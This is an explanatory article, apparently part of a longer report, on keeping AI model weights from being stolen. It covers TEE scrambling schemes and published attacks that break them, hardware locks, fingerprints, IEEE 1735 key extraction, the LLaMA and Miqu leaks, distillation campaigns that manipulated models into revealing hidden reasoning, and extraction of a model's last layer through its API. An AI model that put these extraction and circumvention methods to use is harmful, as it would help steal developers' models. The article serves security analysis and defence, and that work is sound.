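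Other designs expose all the large weight matrices but scramble them first. Most of the work in a layer consists of multiplying the input X by a matrix of weights W. The TEE can multiply each column of W by a secret number and then shuffle the columns. If D stands for the scaling and Π for the shuffle, or permutation, the graphics processor receives

W̃ = WDΠ

It calculates XW̃ and returns the result to the TEE, which reverses the shuffle and then the scaling:

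(XW̃)Π⁻¹D⁻¹ = XW

This is cheap because the TEE only has to reorder and divide the results.

Suppose a private matrix has three columns of two numbers each. The TEE multiplies the columns by 2, 5 and 3, then moves the last column to the front.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published model | (3.1, 1.0) | (1.0, 1.9) | (−1.0, 3.1) |
| Private model | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (−1, 3) |
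| Scrambled model | (−3, 9) | (6, 2) | (5, 10) |

For the input (2, 1), the private model's answer is 7, 4, 1. The graphics processor computes 3, 14, 20 from the scrambled columns. The TEE moves the 3 back to the end, then divides 14, 20 and 3 by 2, 5 and 3 to recover 7, 4, 1.

The scrambled matrix alone doesn't reveal the columns' original order or scales, but a thief can estimate both by comparing it with the published matrix. If each column is drawn as an arrow, scaling changes only its length, and shuffling changes only its place in the list. The scrambled column (6, 2) still points in the same direction as the private column (3, 1), and in almost the same direction as the published column (3.1, 1.0), so the thief can tell that it belongs in first place. It is 1.94 times as long as the published column, so dividing by 1.94 gives (3.09, 1.03), which is very close to the private weights.

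In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) turned this into an attack called ArrowMatch. Real columns are much easier to match than those in the example, because they contain hundreds of numbers and unrelated columns point in very different directions. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle, fine-tuning moved a column by an average of 0.0006, while the nearest wrong column was 0.80 away.

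ArrowMatch returned more than 99% of the columns to their original positions. Wang and colleagues then corrected the lengths by fine-tuning on a small amount of data. They tested five scrambling schemes on language and image models with up to 1.5 billion weights. On average, the stolen copies were 1.67 times as accurate as copies made without the exposed weights, compared with 1.70 times when the models had no protection.

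Fine-tuning alone does not repair scrambled weights. When Wang and colleagues skipped the matching and trained the scrambled model directly, it did little better than guessing, and worse than a copy trained from the published model. The matching requires a published relative of the stolen model, so they acknowledge that simple scrambling may still protect a model trained from scratch.

### A better mask and how it failed

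Wang and colleagues also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions. The TEE picks a secret column v and adds a different multiple of it to each weight column w before shuffling:

w̃ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

The secret numbers pᵢ and qᵢ differ from column to column. The TEE needs only one extra multiplication, of the input by v, to correct the results. On a PC with Intel's SGX, the largest model took 6.4 seconds per input with ArrowCloak and 23.3 seconds when run entirely inside the TEE. When ArrowMatch was used to attack models protected by ArrowCloak, the stolen copies were only 1.10 times as accurate as copies made without the exposed weights.

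Wang and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for ArrowCloak's security. They rewrote the scheme to resemble Learning with Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe is hard and use as the basis for real encryption.

A year later, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, showed that the argument ran in the wrong direction. To prove a scheme secure this way, its designers must show that anyone who could break it could also solve the hard problem. Making the scheme resemble the problem doesn't show this, because there may be an easier way to break the scheme than solving the problem.

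Liu and colleagues found a way to recover a model scrambled by ArrowCloak. ArrowCloak pushes every column of weights along the same line, v, and this shared push is easy to detect across hundreds of columns. They used a standard calculation to find the direction in which the columns vary most, which matched v to within 0.032 degrees. They then removed that direction from both the scrambled and published columns, matched what was left, and worked out the scales and masks. On BERT, a small language model, the attack took about 11.5 seconds and required no queries to the real model. The recovered copy gave the same answer as the original on 99.5% of test inputs.

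ArrowCloak could use more secret directions, but each one adds work for the TEE. With 64 directions, the recovered copy of BERT still agreed with the original 95.5% of the time. With 512, agreement fell to 48%, which makes the copy useless on a test with two possible answers. But correcting the results then took the TEE as much arithmetic as running the protected layers itself.

Changing the secrets regularly may not help either. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* shows that the weight scrambling in seven published schemes uses only four operations. Besides shuffling and scaling, a scheme can alter a few scattered weights (S) or add a mask built from a few shared directions (L). However a designer combines these operations, the result can be written as

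W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ

so stacking more layers of them produces nothing new. Altering a few weights barely turns a column, and the shared mask leaves most of its dimensions untouched.

The researchers' attack, Collapse, compares at least four differently scrambled versions of the same matrix, which a device produces when it refreshes its secrets. Across ten combinations of model and task, stolen copies of models protected by the full four-part scheme averaged 90% accuracy, compared with 91% for unprotected models and 63% for copies made without the exposed weights.

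LoRO was one of the schemes that *Collapse* broke. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) had reported that the scheme slowed a model by a factor of only 1.49, compared with 112 for running everything in the TEE.

Collapse proposes mixing both columns and rows so that no exposed column corresponds to a single private one. This reduced the average accuracy of stolen copies to 62%, with about the same running overhead as ArrowCloak. But the paper tested this defense only against its original attack, not one adapted to the defense, and does not claim that it is secure in general. ArrowCloak had looked nearly as good before anyone designed an attack for it.

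### Masks that repeat

Scrambling schemes must also protect the data that travels between the TEE and the graphics processor. In one such scheme, TransLinkGuard, the TEE adds a random mask m to some of this data before shuffling it. When the result comes back, the TEE subtracts the mask's effect, mW. Computing mW for a new mask takes as much arithmetic as the layer itself, which defeats the purpose of using the graphics processor. A practical system is therefore likely to prepare a few masks in advance, perhaps ten, and mix them in random proportions.

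Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) broke a simulated system of this kind in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*. The attacker first gives the TEE an input of zeros, so that only the shuffled mask comes out. After about a dozen tries, the attacker knows every direction the masks can take and can filter them out. The attacker then sends inputs that are zero except for a single 1 and learns the shuffle from where each 1 ends up.

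Recovering the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, took about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The attack also worked at the dimensions of a model with 405 billion weights. It does not need a published related model, so training a model from scratch does not prevent the attack. The attacker must be able to choose what goes into the TEE. Many designers assume the device's owner will only watch, but someone who controls the device has no reason to limit themselves to watching.

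Using a new mask each time would stop the attack, but it made the system 37 to 55 times slower. In one test, the wait for the first word of an answer rose from 3.6 seconds to just over three minutes. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues describe the same trade-off in existing schemes, which are either efficient but insecure or slow but with security guarantees. They propose another scheme intended to avoid this trade-off.

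### Tying a model to a key or a chip

A developer can also train a model to depend on a secret key. HPNN, a design by Chakraborty and others, uses the key during training, and the finished weights work properly only on a device whose trusted hardware contains that key.

Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, looked for locks that use differences between ordinary chips. Their "soft" locks exploit the fact that chips handle different number formats efficiently, or can skip different proportions of zero weights. The developer trains the model to do well in the configuration that suits the authorised chip and badly in another:

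loss = L(authorised) + λ(ε − L(unauthorised))²

Here L measures the model's errors, ε is the high error the developer wants on other hardware, and λ sets how much this second aim counts. One image model with a quarter of its weights removed scored 93% in the authorised configuration and 10%, no better than guessing, in the unauthorised one. Some combinations worked badly. A lock meant to separate two 8-bit number formats cut accuracy on the authorised chip by 41 percentage points, and the other chip did only 6 points worse.

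Retraining a locked model took about as much computing as training it originally, and did not always restore its performance. But a thief can imitate the authorised configuration in software. In later results from Clifford and colleagues, this cut a language model's speed by a little under half. That slowdown would be a nuisance to a company serving millions of customers, but probably not to someone who wants a private copy.

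"Hard" locks encrypt the weights with a key derived from some property of the chip. One such property is the number of clock cycles a graphics processor takes to do a series of additions. This gives a key of at most 20 bits, or about a million possibilities. For a small image model, Clifford and colleagues measured about 1.3 seconds per guess with their best encryption method, so one computer could try every key in 16 days. A thief may not need to guess, because processors of the same design often give the same count and the thief could buy one.

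A stronger key comes from the pattern of ones and zeros that a chip's memory cells settle into when it powers on. The pattern differs from chip to chip and gives more than 256 bits, far too many to guess, but using it requires firmware that isn't yet available.

Even a perfect hard lock protects only against someone who has the file but not an authorised chip, because the owner of an authorised device can still look for the unlocked weights in memory. Clifford and colleagues exclude attackers with physical access to authorised hardware, and state that none of their locks provides security on its own. The locks would be useful against an intruder who copies a file from a company's storage, but much less so against the owner of an authorised phone.

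Device makers can use a related method to control which models run on their hardware. *AttestLLM* (2025) puts watermarks in the values that pass between a model's layers, and the device's TEE checks for them. This protects the device maker's business, but it doesn't stop anyone from running a stolen model on a different computer.

### Calculating without decrypting

Homomorphic encryption would avoid exposing the weights at all. In some versions, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum. In the earlier example, the private column is (3, 1) and the input is (2, 1). A device that has only the encrypted 3 and the encrypted 1 can multiply the encrypted 3 by itself, then by the encrypted 1. The result is an encrypted 7, the correct output, and the device learns neither weight.

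After the first layer, both the data and the weights are encrypted, so the device has to multiply encrypted numbers together, which is harder. It also has to compute the network's non-linear steps on encrypted data. In practical schemes, each operation adds a little noise to the encrypted numbers, and the device must run a computationally intensive procedure to clear the noise before it corrupts the answer.

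In 2026, Saini and colleagues still considered the method often too slow for language models that must respond quickly. They described TEEs as more practical, even though fresh masks alone made TEEs dozens of times slower.

Besides being slow, this approach produces an answer encrypted under the same key as the weights, so a device that could decrypt the answer could decrypt the weights too. The developer would have to decrypt each answer on its own server, which rules out offline use, or put the key in a TEE and depend on that hardware again.

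### Fingerprints

A fingerprint may show where a stolen copy came from, though it doesn't make the copy useless. *OML*, by Cheng, Contente and colleagues, describes a system in which the developer fingerprints each recipient's copy of a model by training it to give secret responses to a different set of secret phrases. An investigator can pose as an ordinary customer of a suspicious service, enter the phrases and identify the copy from its responses. Recipients put down a deposit, which they can lose if they break the licence.

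Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security", because the penalty comes after the violation. It works only if the thief lets outsiders use the model, since the investigator has to question it. Recipients who compare their copies might also be able to block responses that only one copy gives.

A thief may also fine-tune the model, which could weaken the secret responses because they are learned behaviour. A developer would need to test its fingerprints against the kinds of training a thief is likely to use.

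The weights themselves are a more durable identifier. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, fine-tuning barely changed the directions of the weight columns, so an owner who obtains a suspect file could recognise a fine-tuned copy by comparing columns. Shuffling and scaling the columns would not disguise the copy, because ArrowMatch can undo both. But the measurements covered ordinary fine-tuning of small models, and a thief trying to erase the resemblance might change the weights much more. The comparison also can't show which customer leaked the model if every customer received the same weights.

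## What happens when secrets are shipped to business customers and partners?

Tracing a leak is most useful to a developer when its customers are known companies under contract. Film studios and game publishers seldom know who broke their protection, but sellers of chip designs and expensive business software deal mainly with identified firms. Some AI developers have also given weights to selected customers and researchers. Contracts and lawsuits did a lot to stop large firms from running more copies of a program than they had paid for, but they did much less to stop individuals from posting files anonymously.

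### Chip designs that only the software should read

A modern chip can contain hundreds of ready-made blocks, such as processors, encryption units and neural network accelerators. Chip makers buy many of these from other companies, which deliver them as written descriptions of circuits. The buyer has to combine the block with its own design, but the seller doesn't want the buyer to read the description or pass it on.

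IEEE 1735, a 2015 standard from the engineering association IEEE, is supposed to make this possible. *How Not to Protect Your IP* (Speith, Schweins and colleagues, 2021) explains that the seller encrypts the description under a session key, which serves as a content key. The seller then encrypts the session key separately for each brand of design software the buyer might use, and puts everything in one file with rules on what the software may show. The buyer loads the file into the design software, which contains a private key. The software uses the private key to recover the session key, decrypts the description and works on the circuit.

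The standard lists the buyer as a possible attacker, yet the design software runs on the buyer's own computers. The standard also recommends that every copy of a software product use the same private key, and it lets the vendor build that key into the program. Someone who extracts the key from one copy can decrypt every block prepared for that product. Most blocks work with several products, so a thief can target the one whose key is easiest to extract.

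Researchers had already found weaknesses in the encryption itself. CERT Coordination Center's *IEEE P1735 implementations may have weak cryptographic protections* (2017) describes how an attacker could feed altered files to the design software and work out the hidden text from its responses, without finding a key. An attacker could also insert malicious circuitry into an encrypted block. The IEEE responded by asking companies to secure their supply chains and sign agreements with users, but did not change the standard.

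Authenticated encryption was a known remedy for those flaws. Speith and colleagues wanted to know whether the standard would be safe even with good encryption, so they tried to extract the private keys from the design software. They recovered all 13 keys in the six products they named and withheld their results on a seventh.

| Design software | How it protected its keys | Keys recovered | Time taken |
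|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Quartus Prime | Split into two stored numbers | 1 | 1 hour |
| Cadence Xcelium | No protection | 2 | 1 hour |
| Lattice Radiant | No notable protection | 1 | 3 hours |
| Siemens ModelSim | White-box cryptography | 3 | 3 days |
| Microsemi Libero SoC | Obfuscation, debugger detection, key split into four numbers | 1 | 1 week |
| Xilinx Vivado | Obfuscation, debugger detection, white-box cryptography for four keys | 5 | 2 weeks |

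For some of the unprotected products, finding the key took less time than installing the software. A master's student with eight years' experience analysing programs did the reverse engineering with a PhD student in hardware security. An experienced cryptographer helped them attack the white-box programs. A chip company could easily hire people with these skills.

Microsemi had left a decoy key in memory, and the researchers found it first. They had no encrypted block to test it on, so they learned it was fake only when they asked the company. A thief with a real encrypted block would have noticed immediately.

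The white-box program in Xilinx's software was the same one Google had used in Widevine, whose key Tomer Hadad published in October 2020. Speith and colleagues had finished their own attack that August, and concluded that an outside supplier had probably sold the program to both companies. An attack developed to copy films could therefore also have broken the protection on a chip designer's work.

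The program decrypts with RSA by raising the encrypted number c to a secret power d. A standard shortcut splits d into pieces, each between 0 and 31, and looks up the powers it needs in a table running from c⁰ to c³¹. The white-box version shuffles this table and renumbers the pieces of d to match. There are more than 2^117 ways to shuffle 32 entries, far too many to try. Anyone who knows c could still recognise its powers, so the program also multiplies each entry by a secret factor and cancels the factors at the end.

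The attack relies on choosing convenient values of c. If c is 1, all its powers are 1 and the table contains only the secret factors. If c is 2, dividing the table's entries by those factors leaves powers of 2. A result of 8, for example, is 2³ and must belong to piece 3. The 32 results together reveal the whole shuffle, which gives d. The researchers first had to disable a step that changed some of the numbers depending on the input. Once they understood the program, extracting the key took seconds.

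Reaching that point must have taken nearly all of the two weeks. Speith and colleagues found that strong obfuscation was the only defence that slowed them much, while free tools defeated most of the debugger detection.

### Why better keys would not have saved it

Even if the vendors had hidden their keys perfectly, the buyer could have copied the decrypted circuit from the computer's memory. Speith and colleagues considered running the entire program inside a TEE but judged it too slow. A TEE also wouldn't protect the finished product, which is either a file that configures a programmable chip or a layout for a factory. Both contain the purchased circuit in another form, and an engineer with enough patience can reconstruct how it works.

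A seller could protect the design better by keeping the decrypted copy on a server and letting the buyer work on it remotely. But the buyer would still receive the final file, and some military and infrastructure projects have to do all their design work on air-gapped machines, which have no outside network connection.

The vendors of design software had little reason to spend money on the problem. Few of them sell circuit designs of their own, so other companies bear most of the loss when a key leaks. The standard left protection against tampering to each vendor and called any resulting disclosure "an implementation issue". It also advised vendors to forbid reverse engineering in their licences. Speith and colleagues reply that another agreement won't stop a design thief, who is already breaking the law.

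This reply seems less convincing for large companies. A chip maker that used a stolen block would have to sell it in its products for years, during which the owner might find it, and could lose a lot in court. The study showed that customers could steal designs, but it didn't show that any had. According to the study, most protected blocks also implement well-known interfaces or algorithms and give their owners little advantage over competitors. There may therefore have been little worth stealing, and the same contracts might be less effective at protecting a more valuable secret.

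All the named vendors accepted the findings and either fixed their software or began working on a fix. Siemens rated the problem 9.0 out of 10 for severity. In October 2022 it replaced its private keys, improved its white-box program and added support for customer-specific keys. The last change is probably the most useful, because a stolen customer key should open only the designs made for that customer. Siemens also told companies that send encrypted designs to their customers to have contracts and procedures that limit who can access the designs.

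The IEEE declined several invitations to discuss the attacks and insisted on calling its document a "recommended practice" instead of a standard. A revised version replaced it in November 2023 (IEEE, 2023). AMD's *IEEE-1735 Trust Model* (2024), part of the manual for the former Xilinx software, tells sellers to expect only the "maximum reasonable protection" a tool can give while still doing its job, and warns that vendors may not all be able to provide the same security.

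### Dongles, licence servers and lawsuits

Makers of design software have had more success protecting the programs themselves. *Copyright and DRM* describes how sellers of costly business software first used dongles, small devices that the customer plugged into the computer. The simplest dongle held a serial number, and the program would not run without it. Most dongles received a challenge from the program and returned a response that only a genuine dongle could produce. The most expensive carried out part of the program's work, so a copy of the program was incomplete without the dongle.

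Customers found dongles a nuisance, partly because dongles from different companies interfered with each other. From 1988, vendors could instead use a licence server, which worked like one dongle shared across an office network.

These protections did not have to be very strong. In 1981 Anderson worked for a firm whose stock-control program displayed a fault number every few months and asked the user to call technical support. The number was the licence's serial number, encrypted. If the caller was from the licensed company, support gave them a password that kept the program running. Otherwise, the firm sent a salesperson to visit. A customer who understood the trick could have defeated it easily, but the person who saw the message was usually a junior clerk, who called the number as asked.

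Software vendors relied more on the law as their customers got larger. IBM decided in 1969 not to use technical copy protection, because it would annoy customers and wouldn't stop clever thieves. In 1988 Microsoft made the same choice and set up trade bodies that brought well-publicised cases against large companies for tolerating unlicensed copies. Smaller firms then received letters pressing them to join an approved audit scheme or risk a raid.

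Support also tied customers to the vendor. Companies told stories of firms that had missed a critical upgrade because they hadn't paid for it. Anderson thought a business would be crazy to run unlicensed software once Microsoft began issuing monthly security updates in 2003. Stolen weights depend less on the developer because they keep giving the same answers without updates.

Vendors can go too far in enforcing their licences. A software company director in Scunthorpe, England, sold a program that froze unless customers regularly entered an unlock code. He used this to make one customer pay a disputed invoice, and in 1993 a court convicted him of making an unauthorised modification to a computer. An AI developer that could switch off a partner's model would need to think carefully before doing so in a payment dispute.

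These methods suited cases where a company ran 500 copies but had paid for only 100, because an auditor could count the copies on its machines and the company had assets worth suing for. But an audit would not detect an employee posting a copy online. Business software vendors eventually avoided both problems by running their programs on their own servers and selling access without giving customers a copy. The largest AI developers started this way too, but are now shipping some of their models to customers and partners.

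### Weights leaked by people who were allowed to have them

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and let individually approved researchers download it. About a week later, according to CyberScoop, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and copies spread quickly through file-sharing networks.

Nellis (2023) reported that Meta told Reuters "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it would keep releasing models to approved researchers. The statement leaves open whether an approved researcher leaked the files or somebody got approval dishonestly. Neither would have needed to break encryption on a running model, because Meta was giving approved researchers the weights.

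In a US Senate (2023) letter that June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them and what safeguards it had used. They argued that Meta should have expected the leak, and asked whether it had considered letting researchers query the model remotely or work with it in a restricted environment Meta provided. Within days, VentureBeat covered a report that Meta planned to make LLaMA available commercially. The leak evidently hadn't persuaded Meta to keep its weights private, so Meta's response is a poor guide to how a company would react if it wanted to keep a model closed.

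A model from Mistral, a French developer, leaked through a business customer. Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. The Decoder reported that it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best openly available model, in most early tests by users, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then said on X that the leaker was an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". VentureBeat reported that Mensch called it an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. The leaked copy had rounded weights and carried a watermark.

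Mensch didn't say whether the watermark had identified the customer, so Mistral might have found the employee some other way. The watermark did not deter the leak or undo it. Another user soon produced a version with the rounding reversed as far as possible. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files. He could be relaxed about an old model that Mistral had, in his words, "distributed quite openly". The case shows that a contract with a company may do little to restrain one of its employees, but it doesn't show what would happen with tighter controls on a current model.

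Limiting a model to a few companies still leaves many people with access. Fortune (2026) reported in April that an unauthorised group had been using Claude Mythos Preview since its release, although Anthropic had restricted it to about 40 companies. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim that the group had got in through a supplier's systems. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people at those companies probably had access and thought a leak was almost inevitable. The report described unauthorised use of the model and gave no sign that anyone had copied its weights. Unauthorised use is much easier to fix than copied weights, because Anthropic can cancel a stolen login.

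### Where closed weights go now

The Amazon and Dell offers show that closed models on other companies' premises are now a regular product. Amazon's customers use the models through Bedrock, its platform for running AI models. According to Business Quarter, the intended buyers are organisations with strict rules about where their data may go.

Unlike in Meta's and Mistral's arrangements, the customer here is paying for answers and doesn't need a usable copy of the weights. Amazon also manages the machines itself, so an ordinary employee of the customer shouldn't have a file to post. To get one, someone would have to get past the protection or have an administrator's help.

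Sellers' public promises are mostly about protecting the customer's secrets. Cohere, a Canadian developer, runs models for individual customers through its Model Vault service. It added TEE protection in September 2026, and Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*, reports the company's assurance that neither it nor the cloud provider can read a customer's data. Cohere plans to publish the software that runs the models so that independent auditors can check this. The same kind of hardware can also hide weights from the host, but a promise about customer data doesn't show how well a developer's weights are protected.

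Tools designed specifically to protect weights are at an earlier stage. The security company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, that would tie weights to approved hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that the public demonstration used made-up evidence instead of statements from real chips, so it tested the rules for releasing a model but not the hardware those rules depend on.

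Air-gapped customers are the hardest to supply. The developer can't request a fresh attestation over the network, require the model to regularly renew its permission to run, or monitor a key server for unusual requests. Any server that releases the keys has to be inside the site, under the customer's physical control, so the developer relies on the customer's guards and staff, much as a seller of chip designs does.

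## How do model weights differ from media keys?

The security engineer Alec Muffett thinks controls on partners are a waste of effort because every valuable model is bound to become public anyway. He argued in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* (2025) that the AI industry was repeating three old failures: AT&T's attempt to control Unix source code, governments' attempt to control cryptography, and the entertainment industry's attempt to stop people ripping music and films.

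Nevo, Karpur and colleagues said in a report for the research organisation RAND that protecting weights would become more important as models improved. Muffett attacked the report and expected protecting them to become less important. He thought RAND's advice would suit a company's strategy papers or personnel records but was "utterly useless" for something as big as frontier weights.

Muffett's closest comparison is Unix. Researchers needed the source code, so AT&T gave it to universities under strict licences that people largely ignored. From about 1995, Linux, a free replacement, made the secret code much less valuable. Muffett concludes that a company should give its work away and stay ahead by innovating faster.

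This argument combines two claims, that secrets leak and that somebody will eventually offer a free equivalent. Unix is better evidence for the second. Its code did leak, but Linux, which other people wrote themselves, ended Unix as a premium product. Muffett's main AI example, people running a 671-billion-weight model on $1,500 PCs, also supports the second claim, because the Chinese company DeepSeek chose to publish that model.

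By September 2026, free alternatives had come close to the best closed models in some respects. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model built by further training Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. It scored 50.0% on one programming test, against 50.9% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 53.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On another, Terminal-Bench 4, it scored 27.3% while the two closed models scored 55.8% and 57.9%, so a thief would still have gained a lot from the closed weights.

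The comparison with cryptography is weaker. Hizonner, a commenter on Hacker News, pointed out that the encryption program PGP ran on any computer and had source code short enough to print in a book. Many programmers could have rewritten it, and the people who had it wanted to release it, whereas the companies that own the leading AI models mostly want to keep them secret.

Nobody seems to have answered Muffett directly, but the policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, disagrees with people who think AI can't be protected from governments. He concedes that companies will probably fail to protect most of their research ideas, which an employee can memorise and pass on in a sentence or two. Weights are too big to memorise, and few people need direct access to them, so he thinks companies should concentrate on protecting the weights of their most capable models.

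Brundage is thinking of a data centre with guards, monitored cables and several people approving any transfer. A developer can demand some of these protections from a partner but can't demand any from the owner of a phone, so the answer to Muffett depends on where the weights are.

### Copying a model through its answers

A model's user needs only its answers, whereas a film's viewer has to receive the whole film. This difference helps the defender both at partners and on edge devices, but only while something prevents the machine's owner from reading the weights in memory. The answers also reveal some information about the model, and attackers have found two ways to use it.

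The more common one is distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Later that year, Anthropic attributed another 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

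US agencies support the general accusation. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name six Chinese companies and call distillation the core of those companies' development strategy. Some details in the advisory are unreliable. For example, the agencies say that DeepSeek copied from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, before either model was released. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence when it linked another campaign to Moonshot.

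Distillation produces a new model that imitates the original but may perform worse. Brundage observes that DeepSeek's R1, which people suspected of learning from OpenAI's o1, still trailed OpenAI's best models on various tests. Narrower products are easier to copy. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) reports cheap and accurate imitations of commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search.

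Developers now concentrate on hiding a model's reasoning, the steps it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attackers who obtained this reasoning by manipulating the model into repeating it, without breaking any encryption or reaching stored data.

Anthropic tested how much seeing a model's full reasoning helps someone copy it. 许 (Xu), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reports that a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Hiding the full text lowered the copy's score by 8.6 points, but it's hard to say how much the copy learned from the summaries without knowing its score before training.

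In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that the company's new measures had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99%. The measures, as Xu describes them, stop new accounts from editing the record of a conversation and then asking Claude about its earlier reasoning. Classifiers also look for attempts to extract that reasoning, such as requests to translate it, and Anthropic restricts or bans accounts that keep trying. The company said it had turned away meaningful revenue, because distillers pay for what they use.

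OpenAI reported a similar improvement in November. In its own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). O'Shei objects that customers need to see the reasoning because it often contains the first sign that an automated task is going wrong.

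These defences depend on the developer seeing the requests. A phone's owner can switch it to flight mode and query the model without limit, and there is no account to ban. If the owner can read the app's memory, they can also read the model's reasoning. Distillation therefore helps an attacker more on edge devices than online, though a small phone model is less worth imitating. When the model runs on a partner's premises, the developer could limit and log queries, but many partners want it there so that outsiders don't see their data.

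### Stealing one layer exactly

The other method recovers some of the actual weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20.

A language model gives every possible next word (strictly, every token, which may be part of a word) a score. It calculates the scores z by multiplying a short list of internal numbers, g, by the last layer's weights, W:

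z = Wg

The length of g is called the model's width. It is usually a few thousand, while there may be 100,000 possible tokens, so the scores can't vary freely.

A tiny model with four possible words might score them 3, 1, 4 and 7 after one prompt, 1, 2, 3 and 4 after another, and 4, 3, 7 and 11 after a third. The third list is the sum of the first two. If every other list is also a mixture of those two, the model's width is 2. With a real model, the attacker finds the width by collecting a few thousand lists and counting how many are independent. The attacker can also recover W from the same lists, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns that can't be undone from the scores.

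OpenAI showed customers probabilities for only the five likeliest tokens, but it let them raise the score of any token they chose. Carlini and colleagues pushed four tokens at a time into the top five, read off their probabilities and subtracted the boost.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports finding the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for as little as $200, and estimates that extracting its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. The researchers had OpenAI's permission, and the company confirmed the results. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

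The last layer is a small part of a large model. In the biggest LLaMA model, which has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it would contain about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the earlier layers, because the calculations there are not linear.

Two years later, the known attacks on restricted interfaces revealed even less. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) assumed that the attacker can see only the probability of each token the model produces and time its responses. Across 32 open models, they estimated the width with an average error of 23%. For models with at least 3 billion weights, their estimates of the number of layers and weights were off by about 53%. The attack recovered none of the weights themselves. It needed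 more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million.

Some interfaces are less restricted. *What do your logits know?* (2026) says that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models still show scores for the top 20 tokens. But Carlini's method also relied on adjusting scores, and major providers have removed or limited that ability.

Someone who can attach a debugger to an app on an edge device may be able to read every score directly, so the restrictions on online interfaces don't help. But that person can probably find the whole model in memory, and so has little reason to reconstruct one layer of it.

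### A short key and a very long file

The content key for a film or a model is typically 128 bits (16 bytes) long. If anyone can get the encrypted file, as with a Blu-ray disc or an encrypted model inside an app, the key is the only secret. An attacker who finds it can post it in a short message, and anyone with the file can then decrypt it.

A developer that sends encrypted weights only to a partner is better off, because a stolen key is useless without the file. An intruder has to get both, or copy the decrypted weights. Either way a huge amount of data has to leave the building. The time this takes is

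time = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ connection speed

A trillion weights at 8 bits each take up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. Sending them over a 1 Gbit/s connection takes 8,000 seconds.

| Model | File size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights, 2 bits each | 0.75 GB | 6 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 1 trillion weights, 8 bits each | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9 days |
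| 2.8 trillion weights, 8 bits each | 2.8 TB | 6.2 hours | 26 days |

A thief could take the trillion-weight model overnight if the cables ran at full speed. Brundage suggests limiting how much data they can carry per second. A slow connection can still serve many users because text takes up little space. If a model writes 100 tokens a second for each user and a token takes about 4 bytes, a 10 Mbit/s connection can carry answers to roughly 3,000 people at once. The same connection would need nine days to carry the weights, so someone would have a fair chance of noticing the theft.

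The limit is less useful if nobody is watching, since an intruder can send the file slowly over several months. Rounding the weights to 4 bits would also halve the transfer time, though it usually reduces quality. Images and video use far more bandwidth than text, so a partner that uses them would need a higher limit.

An attacker with physical access can copy the weights without sending them over a network. A terabyte fits on a portable drive and takes about 17 minutes to copy at 1 gigabyte a second. Size therefore protects weights on a partner's machines against a remote intruder, but does almost nothing against a technician who can reach the decrypted weights. It doesn't protect a model on a phone at all, because the attacker has the phone.

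### How many people have it, and who can run it

A film goes to millions of strangers, and an AI model on a partner's premises may go to twenty companies. If each company had a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

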